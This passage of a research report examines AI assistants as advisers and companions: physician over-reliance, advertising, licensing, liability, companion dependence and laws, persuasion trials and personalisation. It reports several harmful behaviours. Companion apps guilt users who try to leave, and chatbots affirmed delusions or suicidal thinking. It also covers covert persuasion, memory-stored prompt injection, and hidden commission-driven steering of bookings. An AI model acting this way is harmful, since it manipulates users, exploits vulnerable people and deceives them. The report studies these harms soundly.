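Experts are also prone to over-reliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions first alone and then after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they abandoned their correct answer 35.4% of the time.

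The model's answers came with sources, and the physicians judged whether each source supported the answer. When at least one did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the model is right. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the model is right and the physician wrong, and assume that the physician is right in the rest. The chance that the final answer is correct is then

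- with a supporting source: 0.77*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*)
- without one: 0.34*q* + 0.92(1 − *q*)

A supporting source makes no difference to the chance of a correct final answer when the model is right in 57% of disagreements (*q* = 0.57). If the model is right in 80% of them, a source raises that chance from about 46% to 69%. If it is right in only 30%, a source lowers the chance from about 75% to 48%. A user who doesn't know how often the model is right in disagreements therefore can't tell whether the source is helping. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the sources, because physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to say that a source supported it.

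Other ways of helping people judge an answer have also had disappointing results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered hard medical questions with a model that did or didn't show how uncertain it was. Their accuracy was 65.7% without this information and 61.7% to 64.8% with three versions of it, but the differences weren't significant. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also reviews, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't solve the problem.

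Some evidence suggests that the public is more cautious. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, cites experiments in which people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a physician's. But these experiments mostly recorded intentions, and people who can't get an appointment don't have the option of a physician's advice.

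### Advertising in and beside answers

Even accurate advice may not be impartial. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. The company said it would label the advertisements, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing the answers. It also said they wouldn't appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

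Keeping advertisements apart from the answer removes the worst danger. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, sponsored books gained little from a better position but a great deal from a chatbot instructed to persuade. Even with this separation, a provider that earns money from advertisements has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to prolong conversations and turn them towards things people can buy. For example, someone who asks how to sleep better might need to drink less coffee, which no advertiser pays to promote.

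Professional rules often ban payments that create such conflicts. Since the end of 2012, UK rules have barred financial advisers from taking commission from the providers of investment products they recommend to ordinary customers. No equivalent general rule bans commission for an assistant that recommends mattresses.

Outsiders can also influence the answer without paying the provider. Bot Mutiny cites an NPR report that political campaigns and influence operations write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. Sellers similarly try to influence shopping agents, but here no label can warn the user, because the provider may not know that it is passing on someone's publicity.

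### Licences and the line between information and advice

Human advisers often need a licence that requires training and that a regulator can revoke. The activities that need one vary by country and profession. In England and Wales, anyone may give ordinary legal advice, and the law reserves only a few legal activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. Most US states restrict legal advice itself. An unlicensed person could therefore lawfully answer a question about an employment contract in Manchester, but the same answer in New York could count as unauthorised practice of law. It is unsettled whether a company practises law when its software gives the answer.

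An AI product can also work inside the licensing system. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the English courts. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work, the client approves each step, and the system can't propose case law, an area where AI is known to invent citations.

Licensing rules usually restrict advice but not information, and the difference depends largely on how closely the words fit one person's circumstances. For example, a leaflet on how to contest a debt is information, but telling a particular debtor which defence to use is advice. A general-purpose assistant can move from information to advice within a conversation whenever the user adds a personal detail, and a notice saying "this is not legal advice" doesn't change what the user does with the answer.

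Finance has the most developed rules for separating information from advice. In the UK, a business generally needs authorisation to advise someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, but not to explain how shares work. Since April 2026, authorised firms can also get permission to offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for a group of customers in similar circumstances. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Lowe v SEC* (1985) that the publisher of an investment newsletter didn't have to register as an adviser, because the newsletter's commentary was impersonal. That exception would be harder to apply to an assistant that has seen its user's savings and debts.

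Some people object to such a strict line. Upsolve, a New York charity, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help people answer debt-collection lawsuits using a simple form. It argued that the state's ban on unlicensed legal advice violated freedom of speech. A judge let the programme go ahead in 2022, but a federal appeals court set that order aside in 2025 and sent the case back to be reconsidered under a test that is easier for the state to meet. A company whose chatbot gives the same help has little reason to assume it is legally safe when even trained volunteers face this challenge.

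### Liability for bad advice

An adviser can be liable to a client even without a contract. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), English law has allowed a person to recover losses from a careless statement if the speaker took responsibility for it and the person reasonably relied on it. Many countries with similar legal systems do the same.

A Canadian tribunal applied such a rule to a chatbot in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

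That customer had advantages that most users of a general assistant lack. He asked a company about its own fares, he could show what the chatbot had told him, and his loss was a known sum of money. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a free chatbot has to show that the provider took responsibility for the advice despite terms of service that disclaim it, that relying on the advice was reasonable, and that the outcome would have been better without it. The provider can also argue against compensation on the grounds that the user chose to follow the advice and so had a chance to avoid the harm.

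### When a chatbot is a medical device

Medical-device law, by contrast, applies before anyone gets hurt. In the UK and the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease in individual patients. Regulators judge this intended purpose by the use the maker declares in the product's labels, instructions and advertising. The maker must show that the device is safe and performs as claimed, and for riskier devices an outside body checks the evidence before sale.

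A provider can therefore stay outside these rules by declaring a different purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet in a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, which *CARE-Bench* cites, 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

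Regulators have good reason not to classify a product as a medical device based on use alone, because people also diagnose themselves with search engines and encyclopaedias, which would then count as medical devices too. Regulators can disregard a disclaimer if a product is advertised as providing a diagnosis, but that doesn't cover a product that answers millions of medical questions and is marketed without medical claims.

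American law has a similar test of intended use, and it exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The exemption covers software for health professionals who can independently review the reasons for a recommendation, but not software that advises patients, who usually can't review those reasons themselves.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A regulator can also let an AI system do a professional's work under supervision and relax the supervision as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Another company's AI system could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines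 in the state.

A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches any of the first 100 patients, but later reviews can only limit the damage and show how often mistakes occur.

The number of patients reviewed also limits what each stage can prove. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 patients without a serious mistake about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients without one, the corresponding limit is about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are minor, but far too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in 200. The review also works only if the physician can see what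 the system failed to ask. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, and a prescription for one can look sensible if the record doesn't mention the pregnancy.

Prescribing goes beyond advice because it changes what a pharmacy may dispense. But the same staged approach could apply to an assistant that only recommends treatments. The provider would have to be willing to declare a medical purpose, and a professional would have to be able to see the assistant's answers.

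### Users with no other adviser

The strongest argument for AI advice is that many people would otherwise get none. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received too little or no help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey found that only about 9% of adults received regulated financial advice in the previous year. For most people without professional help, the alternative to a chatbot is searching the web, asking a relative or doing nothing.

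In a hypothetical group of 100 people who receive a court claim for a debt, 70 would ignore it without help and lose automatically. With an assistant, 50 of those 70 send a defence in time, while another 5 miss the deadline because the assistant gave them the wrong date. A regulator who banned the assistant because of its wrong dates would leave the 50 without a defence and would not help the 5, who would have ignored the claim anyway. But the assistant can harm people who use it instead of seeing a solicitor, because they can lose cases they would have won.

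The evidence only partly supports the access argument. In the study by Bean and colleagues, chatbot users did no better or worse than people using their usual sources, though the models were from 2024. Access to an adviser also helps people less when they can't check its advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that in countries with few clinicians, ChatGPT is more likely to replace professional care than to add to it. A patient there who receives dangerous advice may have no doctor to correct it.

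Some improvements make assistants safer without reducing access. The instruction that Hua and colleagues wrote is very easy to add and takes nothing away from people with no other adviser. It raised the number of conversations that produced a structured summary for the patient to read to a clinician from none of 12 to 10. A patient who finally reached a nurse by phone could then begin with the skipped insulin instead of food poisoning.

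## Assistants that converse and keep company

A user can check a dose against the leaflet in the packet, or a voting deadline against an official website, but a companion's replies offer much less to check. Suppose a man who lives alone talks to a companion app every evening, and one night mentions that his sister forgot his birthday. The companion replies that being forgotten hurts, that he deserves people who remember him, and that he can talk about it for as long as he likes. Nothing in the reply is false, and the companion has taken no action for him. But if it responds to every disappointment this way, he may gradually stop phoning his sister.

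He could also end up better off. Without the app he might have spent the evening brooding, and if it calms him, he might phone her the next day. The outcome probably depends on the person, the product and how long he uses it, so the effects of companionship have to be measured.

In a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Most of them used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

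### From attachment to dependence

People easily become attached to conversational programs. They responded socially even to ELIZA, an early chatbot, and researchers still call this the ELIZA effect. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) argues that language, interaction and a recognisable social role are enough to trigger it. Companion apps add affection, a stable personality and a memory for personal details, and some message the user first. Fraser and colleagues reject the stereotype that users are social failures, because some start out of loneliness but others out of curiosity, and many have human friends as well.

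Attachment can be harmless. It becomes dependence when someone keeps wanting a thing that no longer gives them much pleasure or benefit. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can stay strong after liking fades, as in gambling and drug addiction.

Dependence on an AI companion can draw people away from others, partly because time spent with the companion is time they could have spent with friends. Ordinary friendship may also start to seem like hard work by comparison, because the companion is never busy or offended and never needs help.

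An assistant can also reinforce a user's unfounded beliefs, and isolation makes this danger worse. Suppose a user suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her. The assistant treats this as plausible and asks for details. She supplies some, and the next reply builds on them, because a language model works from the text so far. After a few weeks, the conversation contains hundreds of messages that treat the plot as real. A friend might have objected on the first day, or noticed that she had stopped sleeping. The same process can reinforce thoughts of self-harm.

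### Companions that discourage leaving

A provider that earns money from subscriptions or advertising has a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how six companion apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, reply when a user tries to leave. A GPT model played the user and, after four exchanges, said goodbye with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently sorted all 1,200.

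More than a third of the companions' replies to a goodbye used a manipulative tactic. Some complained that the user was leaving too soon, or implied that the companion would suffer if abandoned. Others hinted at something the user would miss, pressed the user to answer a new question, or ignored the goodbye. A few described physically holding the user back. In follow-up experiments with people, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly by provoking curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

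Those figures start from a low base because most people leave after saying goodbye. Staying five minutes longer matters little on one evening, but doing so every evening for a year adds up to about 30 hours. The audit also can't show that the providers intended this, because a model trained on romantic fiction might write a clingy farewell without instructions. But one of the six apps, the wellbeing app Flourish, used none of the tactics, so providers can evidently avoid them.

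### Two month-long trials

Short studies often find that companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that people who used one daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite several other studies with similar results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Relief after a conversation is a benefit, but it doesn't show what happens after weeks of use.

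Two larger trials each lasted about a month:

| | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 981 | 2,028, plus 1,506 who had a single conversation |
| Amount of use | At least 5 minutes a day | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday |
| Model | GPT-4o | Five versions of Llama 3.1 70B |
| What the researchers assigned at random | Text or one of two voices; free, personal or impersonal topics | How warm the model was; emotional or political topics; memory or none |
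| Group with no chatbot | None | None |

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI found that after four weeks of using a chatbot, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. Voice chatbots seemed better than text chatbots at ordinary levels of use, but the advantage faded among people who used them for longer each day.

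At the end of the trial, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start. This is the trial's most worrying finding, but also one of its weaker ones, because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or people who are getting lonelier may talk for longer.

Kirk and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning the warmth of the model at random. As a language model works, it turns text into long lists of numbers. The researchers identified a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector, that goes with friendly, self-disclosing, relationship-seeking replies, and added some multiple of it:

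*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's internal state, *v* is the steering vector and λ sets the vector's strength. At λ = 1 the model was very warm, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Users can't override this setting through conversation as easily as they can a written instruction.

The warm versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. The gap in attachment grew over the month, with people using the warm versions reporting about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. They also wanted future AI companionship more, again by about 6 points. Yet their emotional and social health ended up no better than that of people using the cold versions.

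The effects were strongest at a moderate dose, about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28, already closer to the dose that produced the most attachment than to neutral.

Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting rose while liking fell in about 23% of participants. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a warm version than among those who used a cold one (one extra person in every 23). When the warm version also discussed emotional subjects, which is closest to real companionship, the difference was about 9 points (one in 11). The pattern is an early sign of dependence, not a clinical diagnosis, and many of those people may have lost interest once the study ended.

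The trials seem to disagree about whether personal conversations make people more dependent on the model. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that people assigned emotional topics relied on the model more than those assigned political topics, and had slightly worse emotional health. The different comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement, since people who chose their own topics in Fang's trial could also talk about themselves. The type of prompt may matter too, since reflecting on what one is grateful for, as one of Fang's daily prompts suggested, is quite different from going over a quarrel.

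### Vulnerable users

A companion whose average effect is near zero can still do great harm to a few people. Suppose it causes a serious crisis in one user in 10,000 each year. In a month-long trial with 2,000 people, the expected number of crises would be about 0.02 (2,000 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 12), so researchers would almost certainly see none. Among 100 million users, the same rate would mean 10,000 crises a year. Researchers also monitor participants for signs of distress, which makes a trial safer than ordinary use.

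The trials offer some clues about who is at risk. In the study by Fang and colleagues, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier after four weeks, and people who had used companion apps before were more dependent on the chatbot. These results were exploratory and don't establish cause, since a person's history can't be randomly assigned.

Most evidence of severe harm comes from individual cases, several of which Fraser and colleagues describe. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after a long romantic exchange with a chatbot on Character.ai. A Belgian father died after a chatbot on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT while in acute distress. Jaswant Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after exchanges with a Replika companion. There are also reports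 of mania and psychosis following prolonged use.

The cases have features in common, including intense emotional conversation, agreement with harmful or delusional beliefs, and no effective referral to a person. Fraser and colleagues treat them as warnings of how serious harm could happen, but accept that they don't prove a general causal link. Someone may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger. Companions may also prevent some suicides, which wouldn't appear in case reports.

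OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, but with that many people at risk, a safeguard that worked for 99% of them would still fail about 12,000 each week.

### Persuasion

The political companion in the Ada Lovelace Institute's scenario slowly made its user more intolerant. How likely this is depends on how persuasive AI is in conversation and how often it has a chance to persuade users in ordinary conversations.

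The evidence on the first point is strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the three that measured opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The comparison group chatted about a neutral topic.

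| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 |

The AI models' advantage came mainly from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI model to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as much as accurate ones.

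In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, an AI model raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p. Most of the effects on opinion wore off. Among the people the researchers could question again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

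These participants had agreed to discuss a set topic for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 of them entered the experiment. For one group, the assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

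The eight covert weeks shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a fuller scale of three questions, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations respectively, where a standard deviation measures how widely opinions differ between people.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. If the instruction had no effect on those people, the average effect on the other 60% was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations, which is still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert group also saw at most one passing remark per conversation, which is much weaker than a sustained argument.

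A provider can make its assistant raise a particular subject, but people notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, which quickly caused a scandal.

Velez and colleagues studied an assistant for eight weeks, which is short for a friendship. A companion might also have more chances to influence its users, because they talk about their lives at length. But Velez and colleagues found no sign in their weekly surveys of an effect building up over time, so a slow political drift like the one in the Institute's scenario is still mostly conjecture. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether tailoring a message to its recipient makes it much more effective.

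### Companion laws

Until 2025, companions attracted little regulation of their own. The EU's AI Act, for example, mostly requires providers to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The deaths of teenagers changed that quickly, and the new laws define their subject in very different ways:

| | Covers | Leaves out | Main duties | Status and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | AI designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Customer service, internal business tools, and products designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help | Refer users at risk of self-harm to crisis services; disclose that it is AI at the start and every three hours | In force since November 2025; the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
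| California (SB 243) | AI with adaptive, human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | Products used only for customer service, productivity or technical help; most game characters; simple voice devices | Crisis protocol; disclosure if a reasonable person could be misled; for minors, break reminders and limits on sexual content | In force since January 2026; injured users can sue |
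| Australia (online safety code) | Online services that can generate or give access to restricted material, such as content encouraging self-harm | No exemption for practical tools, but duties depend on risk | Assess the risk; check ages if it is high; check ages or add safeguards if it is medium | In force since March 2026; penalties of nearly A$50 million |
| China (draft rules) | Public services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally | Services without emotional interaction | Remind users after two hours; bring in a person if a user threatens suicide; let users leave freely; get guardians' consent for minors | Published for comment in December 2025 |

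Which products these laws cover depends as much on their exemptions as on their definitions. Fraser and colleagues point out that California exempts products used *only* for practical purposes, while New York exempts those designed and marketed *primarily* for them. People use ChatGPT for more than practical purposes, so California's law appears to cover it. It is unclear whether New York's law does, although some of the gravest cases involved ChatGPT rather than a dedicated companion app.

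Australia's code avoids this problem by classifying services by what they can produce, regardless of what their makers call them. It also places duties on websites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face. But the code is much better suited to dangerous content than to unhealthy relationships, because a companion can console a man about his forgotten birthday night after night without producing any restricted material.

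California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face liability. OpenAI supported the bill. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

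Time limits reduce use, and heavier use was associated with greater loneliness in the trial by Fang and colleagues, though it may not have caused it. Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth increases attachment is better supported, and many of the state laws address this for minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes Washington State's limits on "manipulative engagement techniques", which include imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

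By mid-2026 about a dozen US states had laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All of them require a protocol for suicidal users and reminders that the user is talking to AI. Most also require operators to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from having romantic exchanges with minors, manipulating them or making them emotionally dependent. Reminders must appear every three hours for all users in Colorado, Georgia and Iowa, every three hours for minors only in Idaho and Nebraska, and every hour for minors in Connecticut and Washington. Georgia and Washington also require crisis protocols to cover eating disorders. Most of the laws exempt virtual assistants and business tools, so they could fail to cover a general-purpose product that people use for company.

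New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2026 and sent it to the governor. The bill would require age verification and prohibit features that simulate emotional relationships with minors, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

Much of the enforcement so far relies on older laws. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards from OpenAI. Character.ai's parent company is in bankruptcy, and its main assets include users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships, a problem the companion laws barely address. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general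 asked in October 2026 for protections in any sale and warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on use by minors.

### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois regulates a professional service, therapy, rather than a kind of relationship. Since August 2025, its law has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for administration and, with the client's consent, for some supporting work such as preparing records, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

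This law covers products that advertise themselves as therapists, and it targets claims like those of some Character.ai characters, which presented themselves as psychologists. A companion that only chats with users about their week, even if they describe their depression, probably falls outside it. A provider can therefore avoid the law by not using the word "therapy", much as the maker of a health chatbot can avoid medical-device rules by declaring another purpose.

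The ban may also keep out products that work. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used Therabot, a chatbot designed for treatment, or joined a waiting list. After four weeks the Therabot users had improved more. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, so the trial provides little evidence about unsupervised companions. But it suggests that a state could permit AI therapy with supervision, as Utah has done with acne prescriptions.

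### Whether disclosure helps an attached user

Nearly all these laws require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human. One objection is that attached users already know this. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to AI, and most continued to believe that AI isn't conscious, but their sadness at parting from it still grew. Fraser and colleagues explain that people can let themselves respond to a companion as if it were human while they talk and take a more detached view afterwards, much as a reader can cry over a character in a novel.

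Labels also do little to protect people from persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Telling them that AI had written a policy message didn't make it less persuasive, even though most of them believed the label. The experiment used single political messages, and users have far more reason to trust a companion than a message like that.

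The timing of reminders is another weakness. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after three hours of continuous conversation would rarely, if ever, have reached any participant, including those who became lonelier.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that it imposes almost no burden and helps people who are mistaken, such as a child, or an adult who believes a character's claim to be a doctor. A reminder might also help by interrupting the conversation, regardless of its wording. Someone who has been meaning to go to bed for an hour may need only a pause, particularly if the companion responds to every goodbye with a new question. Lawmakers could test this by randomly varying the timing and wording of reminders, and by measuring sleep and time with friends as well as time in the app.

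Besides disclosure, the laws require crisis protocols and limits on sexual content, which work whether or not a user believes the notice. OpenAI's own rules for ChatGPT go further in some ways by directing the model to respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs and respond to signs of emotional reliance. Fraser and colleagues consider this the most advanced approach to unhealthy relationships, but OpenAI can change its rules at any time and nobody outside the company can enforce them. Fraser and colleagues want a general duty of care, which would make providers accountable for harms that no list of forbidden content covers.

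Such a duty would have to cover how a provider ends or changes a relationship. When Replika and OpenAI reduced their chatbots' warmth to limit dependence, some users reacted with anger and grief, and OpenAI restored the more intimate features. Suddenly making a companion less warm may protect future users but harm those already attached, so Fraser and colleagues recommend introducing restrictions gradually and with notice.

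## How personalisation changes each role

The warmth of a companion is usually a design choice that applies to everyone who uses it. Personalisation adapts an assistant to one user, and it affects executors and advisers as much as companions. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, express it as a change in how a language model picks its next word:

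p(*wₜ* | *w*₁, …, *wₜ*₋₁, *Uᵢ*)

An ordinary model calculates the probability of the word *wₜ* only from the words before it. A personalised model also uses *Uᵢ*, which represents the user.

### Five forms of personalisation

Suppose a woman lost her job in March. An assistant could adapt to this in five ways:

- She chooses a setting, such as a standing instruction to suggest cheap options.
- The assistant stores a memory, a short note that she lost her job.
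- The provider infers a profile. She never mentions the job, but she asks about benefits and rewrites her CV, and software guesses the rest.
- She connects her email account, and the assistant reads the redundancy letter.
- The provider trains a model on her feedback, so that the kinds of reply she rated highly become more likely.

A user knows about a setting she wrote, but she may never learn about the profile a system has built of her. Kirk and colleagues expect profiling and invasions of privacy mainly where a system learns about people from indirect signals. The drawback of explicit ratings is that systems using them tend to give people more of what they already like.

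Even settings that users control can have side effects. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with sliders for eight personality traits, such as vibrancy and subservience. Participants adjusted the sliders while discussing subjects such as a nightmare or a difficult team project. They valued the control, but also saw the chatbot as more human-like and trusted it more. The sliders gave the chatbot no new knowledge, so the extra trust may have had little to do with accuracy.

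### How a stored fact reaches a later answer

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how software extracts notes from past conversations, saves them in a memory bank and retrieves those that seem related to a new question, so that the model can read them before replying.

Some products skip the search. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, instructions that people have extracted from commercial assistants suggest that they usually add a fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation. If *M* is the set of notes and *q* is the new question, the model receives

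*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*]

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. When the woman asks for a pasta recipe in June, the model therefore also reads that she lost her job in March. The note doesn't say whether it matters to the recipe, whether she has found work since, or who else may know about it. The model has to work these things out for itself.

### What the user wants and what works on the user

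An assistant can use what it knows about users to help them get what they want or to influence what they buy. If it knows that a woman has lost her job and wants to save money, it could look for cheaper holidays for her. It could also learn that she buys things late at night after a rejection letter, and offer her an expensive training course at that moment.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether she would approve of the rule if she could read it. She would probably accept "suggest cheaper options while money is tight" but not "offer courses when she feels desperate". Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalisation leads to results the user would endorse on reflection, particularly when it relies on indirect signals. A provider can also exploit users without intending to. If it trains an assistant to increase purchases, the training rewards whatever makes each person buy, including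 appeals to their weaknesses.

### Executors: fewer misread goals, more to expose

An assistant that has stored the height of its user's worktop would not buy a washing machine too tall to fit under it. Stored context also lets an executor act before anyone asks. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* gives the example of warning customers before a price rises.

The same context gives an executor more to reveal. *CI-Work* tested workplace agents on simulated tasks that required them to pass on essential information and withhold sensitive details. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and agents that did the tasks better often committed more violations. A likely reason is that an agent that searches thoroughly finds more sensitive details along with the essential information.

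Memory also gives attackers more time. An ordinary prompt injection has to work while the assistant is reading the malicious page. If the assistant saves the hidden instruction as a memory, a page it read in March can influence a purchase in June. Using *HEAMS*, a set of tests for agent memory, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) found that memory systems were harder to poison when they had rules about what to keep and what to recall.

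Personalisation also makes steering harder to detect. The CMA warns that more detailed and persistent personalisation could make steering less visible to consumers. Suppose two hotels are equally good, but one costs £40 more and pays the assistant's provider a commission. The assistant books the more expensive hotel only for the 10% of users whose history shows that they never compare prices. Across one million bookings, those users pay an extra £4 million. A journalist who tests the assistant with new accounts finds no steering, because those accounts have no history. If two friends compare bookings and see different hotels, their different tastes could explain the difference.

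An auditor could expose the bias by running the same user profiles with and without the commission. Only the provider, or a regulator with access to its systems, can run that test.

### Remembered facts in the wrong message

An assistant that writes to other people for its user has to decide which remembered facts each recipient should see. Researchers often judge these decisions by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should be passed on only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where it was shared. A user's high blood pressure belongs in a letter to a doctor, but usually not in one to a financial adviser.

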